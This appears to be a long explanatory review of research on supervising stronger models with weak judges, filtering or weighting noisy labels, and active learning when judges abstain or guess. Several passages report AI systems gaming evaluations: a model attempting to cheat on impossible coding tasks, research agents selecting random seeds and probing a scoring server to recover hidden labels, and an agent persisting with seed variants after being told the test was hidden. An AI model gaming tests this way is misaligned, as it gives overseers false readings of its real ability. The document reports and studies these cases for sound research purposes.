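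Reinforcement learning doesn't always work best with the same training data, however. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) used it to train small models on MATH. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on levels 1 to 3 solved 14.9% of level 5 problems, compared with 12.5% when trained on all five levels. It did worse still when trained on a random sample of the full dataset that was the same size as the easy set, so the difference did not come from the amount of data. A small model probably learns little from the hardest problems because it almost never solves them and so receives few rewards. Yadav and colleagues expect the pattern to reverse in models with 70 billion parameters or more. Chen and colleagues already found that training on harder levels gave models of 3 and 7 billion parameters the best results on a balanced test.

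This complicates the case for filtering. Results from small models may make hard cases look unnecessary even though larger models could learn a lot from them. The larger models are also the ones people will most need to supervise.

Transfer also depends on the task. Exam questions mostly test knowledge that a pretrained model already has, so a few easy examples may be enough to draw it out. Solving a hard chess puzzle may require a skill that easy puzzles don't exercise. In the planning study, the model could solve longer problems of the same kind, but transfer was close to zero or even negative when the researchers represented the problem differently. A program with a million lines of code could be hard to review because it requires a long series of the checks people already make on short programs, or because it contains faults that short programs never do.

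These explanations suggest keeping some training cases from across the range of difficulty, though they don't give a formula for how far a given model will generalize. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) tested a method in which a student model writes solutions and a teacher model corrects them. Student models trained only on very easy or only on very hard mathematics problems generally did worse than those trained on a mixture.

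### When nobody can grade the hard cases

All of these experiments used hard questions with known answers. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute consider tasks without known answers. They examine the plan of having AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Some of this work is easy to check, such as running an experiment. Other parts have no clear standard, and people make systematic errors in judging them, for example when deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about the safety of a more capable one.

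Human approval is a poor label for such judgments, so developers might train agents on a related task that people can grade. For instance, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would then be good at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues raise two problems with this. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, an agent can predict their results very well without learning much about honesty. And someone would have to grade the agent's new experiments to find out whether the skill had carried over, which people can't do reliably.

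They also argue that progress in writing, a common reason for optimism, doesn't show that skills carry over to work that people judge badly. Models trained heavily on mathematics and code have become good at writing, which has no exact answer key either, but people can judge writing fairly well and provide useful feedback on it.

Their argument is mainly conceptual, though they cite evidence that models behave worse on harder tasks. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to solve. That is a reason for concern about unsupervised work, but because the tasks were impossible, the figure doesn't measure how well honest behaviour on easy tasks carries over to hard tasks that can be solved.

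Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Carlsmith argues that much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, but expects more trouble with conceptual research, where people often have little to go on except their own reasoning. Bowkis and colleagues reply that science corrects its mistakes by trying ideas and seeing them fail, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the error. Charlie Griffin similarly argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that some alignment tasks may offer no safe way to try something and learn from the outcome.

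The disagreement therefore depends on whether researchers can predict generalization without grading the final task. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying this on tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, as in sandwiching, and on finished research projects whose results came out after a model's training cutoff. In both cases, researchers could train an agent on easier work, predict how well it would do on harder work, and check the prediction against a known answer.

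## Filtered and unfiltered training compared directly

When a task has known answers, researchers can train one copy of a model on filtered labels and another on all of them, then give both the same test. Burns and colleagues did this in 2023. For each possible answer, such as "yes" or "no", they kept the 5% to 20% of labels in which the weak judge was most confident and trained the strong student only on those.

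The filter helped when only about 60% of the judge's labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. Burns and colleagues saw this on both language tasks and chess puzzles, even though the judges' confidence was usually well calibrated. They did not tune the method carefully, but the pattern fits a simple account of the benefits and drawbacks of filtering.

### Purity, quantity and variety

If a judge's errors are random, learning theory gives a rough exchange rate between the number of labels and their accuracy. For yes/no questions, n labels of which a share p are right teach a model about as much as

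n × (2p − 1)²

labels that are all right. Labels from a coin toss (p = 0.5) are worth nothing. The table applies the formula to 10,000 labels and to a filter that keeps 1,000 of them and makes no mistakes.

| Judge's accuracy | Worth of all 10,000 labels | Worth of the 1,000 kept, if all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 1,000 |
| 70% | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 3,600 | 1,000 |

A filter that keeps a tenth of the labels can therefore beat training on the full set only if the judge's accuracy is below about 66%. Above that, even if every retained label is correct, there are too few to match the full set. For a filter that keeps a fifth, the limit is about 72%. Real filters also let some errors through. If the judge is 60% accurate, about 82% of the retained tenth must be correct to match the full set.

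Label accuracy matters more than the formula implies when errors are systematic, because extra labels don't average those errors out. But filtering can reduce variety, since a judge's most confident labels tend to come from similar cases. A model may therefore learn less from a thousand of them than from a thousand equally accurate labels drawn from the whole range of cases.

Dropping only a few labels can also hurt performance. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 21 language datasets. It trained simple probes on the Llama model's internal activity to predict the Qwen model's labels, and usually removed the 10% of labels that differed most from a probe's predictions. All three versions of this filter generally did worse than training on all of the Qwen model's labels. One possible reason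 is that the probes also learn the Qwen model's consistent mistakes, so the filter may remove unusual cases instead of wrong labels. The learned filter in *Trust Functions* did much better, but it was trained on true labels from a related task.

### Nine agents and a weak judge

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic, April 2026) used AI agents to search for better methods. The judge was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a later-generation Qwen model with 4 billion. Both models had to decide which of two chat replies was better and whether mathematics solutions and programs were correct. The tests mixed questions like those in training with questions from other or harder collections.

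Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data:

- training on all the weak labels
- training on the confident ones only
- drawing labels from the student itself
- training the student to write critiques that help the judge

The best of the four recovered 23% of the performance gap (a PGR of 0.23), so confidence filtering recovered at most that much, even after expert tuning. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. They could run any experiment they liked, share their findings, and submit predictions to a server that returned a PGR. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

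Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. They differ in how they treat labels that look unreliable.

| Method | Treatment of doubtful labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement weighting | Almost ignores labels that a probe of the student contradicts | 0.93 |
| Label estimation | Replaces each label with an estimated probability | 0.78 |
| Selection by fit | Keeps the best-scoring half, with a preference for moderate uncertainty | 0.75 |
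| Two-stage training | Uses the confident half first, then everything | 0.68 |
| Softening | Moves the least learnable labels towards 50/50 and drops none | 0.62 |

Agreement weighting works as follows:

1. It fits a probe to the student's internal activity with contrast-consistent search, described earlier. The end of the probe's scale that agrees with most of the judge's labels counts as "better".
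2. It compares the probe's answer with the judge's label on every pair. If they agree, the pair gets a weight equal to the higher of their two confidence levels. If they disagree, it gets the lower one multiplied by a small number.
3. It draws a new training set in which pairs with high weights appear more often, and trains the student on it once, showing each pair in both orders.
4. It makes small random changes to the student and moves in the directions that make its answers more confident and less dependent on which reply comes first. This step uses no labels.
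5. It repeats the whole process 16 times and averages the predictions, leaving out the extremes.

Suppose the judge is 60% confident and the probe is 90% confident. If they agree, the pair gets a weight of 0.9, although a confidence filter would probably have dropped it. If they disagree and the small number is 0.05, the weight is 0.03. The method can therefore give a high weight to a correct label the judge was unsure of and a low weight to a wrong label the judge was confident in, whereas a filter on the judge's confidence can do neither. The method can't catch mistakes that the judge and the probe share.

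Before any training, label estimation prompts the student model to pick the better reply, using several wordings and both orders, and combines the answers into a starting probability. It then estimates how often the judge errs on different kinds of pairs, using signs such as the judge's confidence and how much the student's answers vary with the wording. Bayes' rule updates the starting probability using the judge's choice and estimated error rate. If the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better but the judge picks B, the updated probability favors B only if the judge's estimated error rate on such pairs is below 20%.

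| Judge's estimated accuracy on such pairs | New label: chance that A is better |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 70% | 63% |
| 95% | 17% |

The new label follows the student's opinion when the judge is no better than a coin toss, and the judge's label when the judge is very reliable. The student trains on the new labels, its improved predictions help re-estimate the judge's errors, and the cycle runs twice. The method has no true labels to measure the judge's accuracy against, so it chooses the error rates that best explain the judge's labels. The quality of those estimates depends on the quality of the student's initial opinions.

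Selection by fit is the only one of the five that explicitly discards a fixed share of the data, and it isn't a confidence filter. It favours labels that are easy to predict from the student's internal representation, that match the labels of similar cases, and that come from regions with plenty of examples. Its fourth measure is highest when the judge is about 89% confident. A label with 99% confidence scores lower, on the theory that the judge may have used a shortcut, and one with 55% confidence scores lower because it is probably noise.

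Two-stage training is the most direct alternative to a filter. The student trains on the confident half of the labels twice, then on the full set three times with smaller adjustments, so it can learn from the doubtful cases without losing what it learned from the clear ones. Softening instead measures how much the student's error on each case falls during training. It treats cases with little improvement as noise and moves their labels towards 50/50, with the largest shifts for the cases that improve least.

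The scores aren't a reliable ranking of these treatments, because the methods differ in other ways too. Agreement weighting, for example, also averages 16 models and includes a long training stage without labels. But all five score far above the tuned confidence filter, and four of them give every label some chance to influence the student.

### How far the agents' methods carry over

The PGRs probably overstate the agents' performance. The agents could submit as many predictions as they wanted, so they chose methods partly by their scores on the test data. In an extreme case, an agent trained many models that differed only in their random starting point, kept the one with the best score, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out some true labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary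 of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that gamed the tests. But the agents still had far more attempts than the two people, which accounts for some of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97.

A hidden test set doesn't always change this behaviour. A commenter on *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, told Claude that its true goal was to score well on data it could not see. Claude's last 13 submissions were still versions of one algorithm with different random seeds.

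The researchers then applied two methods from the chat data to mathematics and code, adjusting their settings but not their design. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, about twice the human baseline. The other recovered 75% on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much weaker for code. A method that relies more on the student than on the judge can therefore fail on tasks where the student starts out weak.

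At production scale, Wen and colleagues tried label estimation on Claude Sonnet 4 with a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had asked it only for a one-letter choice and suspect that letting it reason first might have produced stronger preferences.

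### Are difficult preference pairs harmful or valuable?

Two studies seem to give opposite advice about difficult preference pairs. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the most difficult pairs harm training and recommends dropping them. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) recommends training only on the most difficult tenth.

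Both measure difficulty with a model that has trained directly on preferences. Such a model has an implicit reward for each answer, which shows how much preference training raised or lowered the answer's probability:

implicit reward = β × log(probability after training / probability before)

The constant β sets the scale of the rewards. The reward gap is the chosen answer's reward minus the rejected answer's. A large positive gap means that the model's ranking clearly matches the label, a gap near zero means that the model barely separates the two answers, and a negative gap means that it ranks the rejected answer higher.

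Qi and colleagues rank pairs by this gap. Gao and colleagues use the model's loss, log(1 + exp(−gap)), on pairs it has not trained on. Gaps of 2, 0 and −2 give losses of 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13. The loss rises as the gap falls, so both measures would put the pairs in the same order if the same model computed them. The studies recommend pairs from opposite ends of the same scale, but they also differ in other ways.

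| | Gao and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model that measures difficulty | Copies of the model in training, each trained on half the data and tested on the other half | A separate model that has already had preference training |
| Source of labels | UltraFeedback, which uses automatic scores, and a smaller high-quality set | Human preferences in one main dataset, automatic labels in three |
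| Pairs kept | Easiest 50% or 60% | Hardest 10% |

Gao and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's replies with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Keeping only the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised a Mistral model's win rate on this benchmark from 12.5% to 28.9% and a Llama 3 model's from 15.5% to 25.3%. The filtered models tended to write longer replies, which AI judges often favour. Correcting for length reduced the gains to 12.0 and 6.7 points.

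The researchers argue that the difficult pairs exceeded the models' capacity. On the smaller dataset, the best share of data to keep rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. As with the mathematics problems described earlier, a threshold that suits a small model may be too strict for a larger one.

Wrong labels are another possible explanation. Gao and colleagues reversed the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs, and performance still fell. This is weak evidence that the labels were right, because if 30% of them were wrong, reversing them all would make 70% wrong. Reversing only the labels that conflicted with a separate reward model is stronger evidence, because it raised win rates by less than a point. Wrong labels may still play a part, since difficult pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which contains known labelling errors, than in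 the high-quality set.

Qi and colleagues used their selected pairs to train a 2-billion-parameter reward model. The table shows its accuracy in percent on a standard test. The fourth column gives results for their version of Gao and colleagues' method, limited to the same number of pairs.

| Dataset | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | Gao's method, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (human preferences) | 70.6 | 68.8 | 69.2 | 70.1 |
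| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 73.1 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Training on the hardest tenth of the data beat training on a random tenth for all four datasets, but training on the full set was still better for three. Filtering also caused a large loss of variety that the averages don't show. On the reasoning part of the test, the reward model trained on all of Skywork scored 83.5%, compared with 61.4% for the hardest tenth and 63.4% for a random tenth.

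Qi and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model directly on the pairs. Training on the hardest tenth gave a higher win rate than training on the full set for all four datasets. But a random tenth also beat the full set on three of them, so some of the benefit may have come from training on less data.

These results don't refute Gao and colleagues, who never recommended keeping only the easiest tenth. They had found that keeping a very small share restricts training to the simplest examples and gives poor results. Their view also has support from one of Qi and colleagues' tests. On SHP, training on the hardest 5% of pairs gave an accuracy of 62.8%, nearly eight points below the hardest 10%. The very hardest pairs were probably less useful than the merely hard ones. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain the drop, since 5% of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, more than the 10%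 samples from the other datasets.

A disagreement remains about the pairs in between. The choice of measuring model may not explain it, because Qi and colleagues got similar results with three different models, and Gao and colleagues found that different models learn pairs in much the same order. Neither study trained one model on both the hardest tenth and the easiest half of the same data, which would be the clearest test.

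### Hesitation and disagreement

A low gap can mean that the model is undecided or that it firmly disagrees with the label. Qi and colleagues' ranking puts firm disagreement first, although their mathematical argument covers only gaps of zero or more. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, treat the two situations differently. They score each pair by

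score = size of the judge's gap − size of the model's gap

where the judge is a reward model. The score ignores which answer each of them prefers. It is highest when the judge strongly prefers one answer and the model being trained is undecided.

In one example, the judge preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2 points, while the model preferred the correct one by 5.5. Huang and colleagues' score is the difference, 6.2 − 5.5 = 0.7, which is below the dataset's average of about 1.3, so the mislabeled pair is probably filtered out. A formula that counted disagreement as a larger gap would instead give 6.2 + 5.5 = 11.7 and make the pair a top choice for training.

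They kept 40% of the pairs. Choosing pairs where the judge's gap was large beat random selection, and so did choosing pairs where the model's gap was small. Choosing by the combined score worked best, beating random selection on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points with a Llama 3 model and 6.2 points with a Gemma 2 model. This suggests that developers should distinguish uncertainty in the judge, which may be a reason to drop a label, from uncertainty in the model being trained, which may be a reason to keep it.

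*Less is More* (2025) differs in how it treats pairs the student model is uncertain about. It gives low priority to any pair with a small gap from either a reward model or a preference-trained language model. It also reports that the two gaps are only weakly correlated, so many pairs that look difficult by one measure look easy by the other. Dropping "difficult" pairs could therefore produce very different datasets depending on which gap defines difficulty.

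### Agreement among judges and among neighbours

Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, sorted labels by two kinds of agreement and tested which groups were worth keeping. A model wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning on questions about genes, such as whether suppressing one gene in liver cells changes the activity of another. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model to score each step.

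A majority vote set the label for each step. The votes came from a 32-billion-parameter model prompted in three ways and from three smaller models that tried to complete the reasoning from that step. The researchers then measured how much the votes agreed on each step and, on average, on the 20 steps most similar to it.

| Group | Judges agree on this step | Judges agree on similar steps |
|---|---|---|
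| P1 | Yes | Yes |
| P2 | Yes | No |
| P3 | No | Yes |
| P4 | No | No |

Chan and colleagues chose chains of reasoning that brought the four groups as close as possible to equal shares, whereas a filter based on agreement between judges would keep only P1 and P2. They then used the reward model to pick the best of eight answers about a type of cell absent from its training data. When trained on 100,000 of the chosen chains, it scored about 64.5% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed effects and false alarms, compared with 64.0% when trained on the larger, full set.

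Some training runs also left out groups of step labels. Training on P1 alone, about 62% of the labels, gave almost the same result as training on all of them. Adding P3 to P1 improved performance on the unseen cells, even though P3 did poorly alone. The student could apparently use labels on which the judges disagreed once it had reliable examples nearby. P2 was at least as useful as P3 for predicting whether a gene's activity would go up or down.

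The advantage of the smaller set depended on the model that wrote the answers. With rbio1, a reasoning model built for biology, the full set scored 70.6%, while two versions of the 100,000-chain set scored 68.4% and 69.7%. On a separate task about genetic variants and disease, the smaller sets again led by about one point of accuracy.

The study is also less like human supervision of a stronger model than its name suggests. The largest judge had eight times as many parameters as the student, and the judges had the correct final answer when they labelled the steps. People checking a program they can't understand would have no such help.

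Adding P4 to P1 sometimes improved results, even though a cautious filter would drop P4 first. Chan and colleagues suggest that P4 mixes wrong labels with correct labels on hard steps. Neither measure of agreement can separate the two, so a developer who wants to keep only the correct labels would need a more reliable judge to review P4.

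## Which uncertain cases are worth asking a human about?

A more reliable judge has limited time, so a developer has to decide which cases to send. Filters work on labels that already exist, while active learning uses the model in training to choose which cases people will label, usually choosing again after each batch of answers. A widely used rule, uncertainty sampling, selects the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. For a reward model, these are the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to 50%.

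Uncertainty sampling selects cases for human labeling when the learner is uncertain, while confidence filtering discards cases when the human judge is uncertain, so the two rules aren't opposites. A reward model may assign a 50% probability to each of two replies being better because they are in a language it has rarely seen, although any native speaker could choose between them at once. It may also assign 50% to each of two equally good poems, and then the native speaker can't choose between them either.

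| | Judge would be sure | Judge would be unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Learner is unsure | Uncertainty sampling buys a label and the filter keeps it | Uncertainty sampling buys a label and the filter discards it |
| Learner is sure | Nobody buys a label, though the filter would have kept it | Nobody buys a label, and the filter would have discarded it |

A developer who uses both rules can therefore pay for labels and then delete them. In the earlier worked example, a learner that had learned the 600 easy cases would send mostly hard cases to a judge who is unsure about every hard case.

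Huang and colleagues' score for preference pairs already separated the two kinds of uncertainty, but it used labels from a reward model. Active learning requires predicting, before asking the judge, whether they will be sure.

### How much an answer would teach

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, worked on robots that learn how a particular person wants them to move. The person watches two movements and picks the better one. The researchers score each possible question by its information gain:

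information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | preferences)

H is the entropy used earlier to measure how widely answers scatter, now with logarithms to base 2, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's preferences exactly, averaged over the preferences that still seem possible. A question scores high only if the learner can't predict the answer but the person can give it with confidence.

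In each of these questions, the learner gives both answers a 50% chance.

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if preferences were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person likes both movements equally and tosses a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The person clearly prefers one, but the learner doesn't know which | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| As above, but the person picks the wrong one 10% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

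Uncertainty sampling uses only the first term, so it treats the three questions as equally good. The third row also shows how quickly mistakes reduce the value of an answer. A judge who is wrong 40% of the time, like the one on the hard cases in the worked example, provides 0.03 bits per answer. One answer from a 90% accurate judge provides about as much information as 18 answers from that judge.

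Volume removal, an earlier method in robotics, looks for the question that should rule out the most candidate preferences. To find out how fast a robot should reach for a plate, it might ask someone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. The answer would rule out half the possible speeds, but nobody can see the difference between the two. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a choice between two identical movements gets the highest possible score under this method. The method works in practice only because its search for the best question usually settles on a different one.

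They then compared the two methods with real people. Fifteen took part in simulations of driving a car and tossing objects into baskets, and twelve watched a physical robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings. In the two simulations, they were also less likely to say that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions.

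The method can also account for the cost of asking by subtracting each question's cost from its information gain. It stops when the result is negative for every remaining question, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that this is the right time to stop. If an answer costs the equivalent of 0.1 bits, a question with a 10% error rate is worth asking, but one with a 40% error rate isn't.

All of this depends on a model of when people make mistakes. Bıyık and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry formula, extended in some simulations with an "about equal" option. This formula doesn't account for systematic errors. Suppose a reviewer regularly approves a certain security hole. If the learner can't predict the verdict but predicts that it will be firm, it will give the question a high score, and the reviewer will firmly give the wrong answer. Information gain measures how much an answer reveals about the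 judge's standards. That is the right target for a robot serving one person's tastes, but not for a question whose correct answer the judge may not know.

### What an abstention reveals

Christiano and colleagues excluded pairs that people "could not compare" from their database. In *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016), Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi work out when such responses contain useful information. In their simplest setting, cases lie on a line from 0 to 1. The right label is "no" below some boundary and "yes" above it, and the learner has to find the boundary. The judge sometimes answers wrongly and sometimes abstains.

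Suppose the boundary is at 0.3 and the judge abstains with probability 1 − √|x − 0.3|, one of the examples in the paper.

| Position of the case | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the judge abstains | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

A learner could find this boundary by following the abstentions. It repeatedly asks about the cases a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the line. If the judge abstains clearly more often in the middle than at the quarter point, the boundary must be nearer the middle, so the learner rules out the first quarter of the line and repeats the process on the rest. It also looks at the yes and no answers, and acts on whichever evidence becomes statistically clear first. Yan and colleagues prove that when abstentions rise like this, a learner could count only the abstentions and still need close to the smallest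 possible number of questions.

They also compare a judge who abstains when unsure with one who guesses. Suppose the chance of a useless response falls in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Finding the boundary to within 0.01 then takes on the order of 100 questions with the judge who abstains and 10,000 with the judge who guesses. Both give the same number of useless responses, but only the guesses can mislead the learner. That is a good reason to let annotators say "I don't know", even if a developer later ignores those responses.

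The result for abstentions depends on the strict assumption that the judge's rate of answering falls by at least some fixed proportion whenever the distance to the boundary shrinks by a third. In the example above, it falls by about 18%. If the judge instead abstained 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, the abstentions in that range would not help locate the boundary. Yan and colleagues show that a learner loses little by ignoring abstentions under a weaker assumption, which only limits how often the judge abstains or errs at each distance. Discarding abstentions hurts the learner only when they become more frequent near the boundary.

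A judge who abstains for lack of skill may well break this assumption. Suppose the line now orders programs by complexity, every program above 0.3 has a security hole, and a reviewer abstains more often as programs get more complex. The reviewer answers more often at 0.25 than at 0.5, so the learner rules out everything below 0.25. It then compares programs at about 0.44 and 0.63. The reviewer again answers more often about the simpler one, so the learner rules out everything below 0.44, including the true boundary. Unless the yes and no answers locate the boundary first, the search ends among the most complex programs. The abstentions would help a developer decide where to send a better reviewer, because they show where this one lacks skill, but they don't show which programs are safe.

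The algorithm also needs a fresh response each time it queries the same case, but a reviewer who can't follow a program probably still won't be able to follow it five minutes later.

### When the judge skips the hard cases

Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Abstention Feedbacks*, drop the assumption of fresh responses. Their judge always abstains on the same cases, and an unanswered question uses up as much of the budget as an answered one. The learner maintains one model of the right labels and another of the judge's abstentions. An answer updates both, and an abstention updates only the second. One of their two algorithms picks the case with the highest value of

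1 − r² − (1 − r)² × Σ pᵧ²

where r is the estimated chance that the judge abstains and pᵧ is the learner's probability for label y. For a yes/no case on which the learner is undecided, the score is 0.5 if the judge is certain to answer and 0 if the judge is certain to abstain. It peaks at 0.67 when the chance of abstention is one in three, because the response then also teaches the learner something about the judge.

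They tested their algorithms on sorting online posts into two topics, such as motorcycles and baseball, with up to 300 questions to a simulated judge. The judge skipped some posts and labelled the rest correctly.

| Posts the judge skipped | Share of posts skipped at which modelling abstention helped |
|---|---|
| Posts on unrelated topics | Above 40% |
| The easiest posts | Above 50% |
| The hardest posts | 20% to 40% |

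The benefit was narrowest on the hardest posts, which are the closest match to human supervision. Outside the 20% to 40% range, neither these algorithms nor ordinary active learning did much better than asking about random posts. The algorithms did much better when the researchers gave them a good estimate of which posts the judge would skip, but they had built that estimate from the judge's abstentions on the whole training set. To make such an estimate, a developer would need a long record of the same annotator's earlier work.

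The learner also treats an abstention as unrelated to the right label. In the test with hard posts, the simulated judge skipped exactly the posts nearest the boundary between the two topics, so the learner did not use the kind of clue that Yan and colleagues exploit. Learning to avoid posts the judge would skip saves money, but it leaves the learner with no labels on the hard ones, just as filtering would.

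### Budgets lost to unanswerable questions

A judge who guesses instead of abstaining creates a different problem. If the answers to a question are almost evenly split, a learner can keep asking for a long time without becoming sure which answer is more common. Telling a case that gets "yes" 51% of the time from one that gets it 49% of the time takes on the order of 10,000 answers. Zhu and Nowak (2022) study this behaviour, called noise-seeking, in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*. Mislabelling such a case does little harm, since either label would be right about half the time, but asking about it repeatedly uses up a budget that the learner needed for cases where a mistake matters more.

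Zhu and Nowak prove that this can make any learner perform poorly if it asks about every case where it doesn't know which label is more likely. For any sufficiently large budget of B labels, they construct a task on which such a learner makes avoidable errors at a rate of at least roughly 1/B. Their algorithm can reach a much lower error rate with the same task and budget.

It does so by giving up on some questions. The learner keeps a range of plausible values for the chance that the label is "yes", and the developer chooses a margin γ around 50% within which the answer isn't worth pursuing. With γ set to 5 percentage points, the rule works like this:

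| Plausible chance of "yes" | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| 60% to 80% | Answers "yes" without asking |
| 30% to 70% | Asks |
| 47% to 53% | Stops asking and leaves the case undecided |

Here the learner abstains, rather than the judge. It abstains only when the whole range lies within the margin, so it won't mistake an easy case for a hopeless one just because it has few labels. If the finished model must answer an undecided case, it can pick at random. The number of labels needed grows with 1/γ², so halving the margin γ roughly quadruples that number.

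The argument that undecided cases are harmless assumes that evenly split labels mean there is no right answer. That may be true when a reviewer compares two equally funny jokes. But a reviewer who can't follow a program and guesses whether it is safe will also produce an even split, even though the program is either safe or unsafe. The learner would then stop asking about the programs for which the developer most needs better supervision. Before accepting that a question is unanswerable, a developer could put it to a more skilled judge or give the same judge more help. If the answers remain split, the developer has a much stronger reason to stop asking.

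### Near-ties in human preference data

Some recent methods seek out close calls on purpose. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a reward model has to predict which of two answers people prefer, so it is wasteful to keep measuring a pair whose winner is already clear. Their simpler rule gives each pair the score

score = margin of error − size of the estimated gap

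where the gap is the difference between the two answers' rewards. The rule picks the pair with the highest score. Suppose a developer can ask about one of three pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | ±1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | ±0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.05 | ±0.1 | 0.05 |

Uncertainty sampling would choose C, which has the smallest gap. Several earlier methods use only the margin of error and would choose A, although its winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses B.

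Their rule can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. They analyse a case with d unrelated comparisons, where one has a small gap ε and the rest have a gap of 1. A method based only on the margin of error needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε², while their rule needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With 100 comparisons and a small gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They also prove that, with high probability, a more elaborate algorithm produces a reward model that ranks every pair correctly, and that the number of labels it needs depends on how close the pairs actually are rather than on the worst case.

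These guarantees assume there are no exact ties. The term 1/ε² also grows quickly for very close pairs, from 100 at a gap of 0.1 to 10,000 at a gap of 0.01. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people would choose the better answer in a pair with a gap of 0.01 only 50.25% of the time, and few developers would care which one it was. On an exact tie, the questions could continue indefinitely, so in practice the rule would need a cutoff like the one Zhu and Nowak use.

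Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. They trained a small reward model on top of a fixed language model, adding 50 labels at a time. With their rule, the model predicted held-out preferences more accurately than with five alternatives, including random selection. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first but eventually reached similar accuracy.

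People provided the labels, so the test included real human inconsistency. But each pair had one recorded choice, and the learner "asked" by looking it up, so nobody could hesitate, abstain or answer differently the second time. The experiment therefore shows that the rule works with noisy human choices, but not how well it would work if people could decline to judge the close cases it selects.

On artificial data, uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method, including random selection. Zhao and Jun created 60 pairs with clear winners, which differed in many ways, and 40 near-ties, which all differed in much the same way. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on the near-ties and learned too little about everything else.

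### Language models and the random baseline

A developer can avoid predicting anyone's uncertainty by choosing cases at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared this with active selection while training language models directly on preferences. The model writes several new replies to each prompt, a judge compares some of them, and the model trains on the results before writing more. The active method first selects the prompts on which the model's replies are most uncertain. From those, it takes the pairs of replies with the widest gap between the model's implicit rewards, so unlike Zhao and Jun's rule, it avoids near-ties.

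The table shows how often, in percent, the judge preferred the trained model's replies to the starting model's on prompts about harmful requests. The same judge supplied the training labels.

| Model | GPT-5 mini as judge: random | GPT-5 mini as judge: active | Skywork as judge: random | Skywork as judge: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85.5 | 78.5 | 77.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 | 60.9 | 61.5 |
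| Gemma 2B | 68.5 | 65.1 | 73.6 | 72.7 |

Random selection did better in five of the six comparisons. Each cycle of active selection and training also took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as a cycle with random pairs. Three extra minutes would hardly matter if an expert needed an hour for each label, but active selection would still have to produce a better model. Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model needs so little steering that its own varied replies already provide a good training signal.

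Active selection did offer some protection when the judge was a weaker or more specialised reward model. When the judge was a reward model trained to judge safety, Gemma's average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points after random selection and hardly changed after active selection. The 9.6-point drop is an average over three runs that differed widely, and some of them went badly wrong.

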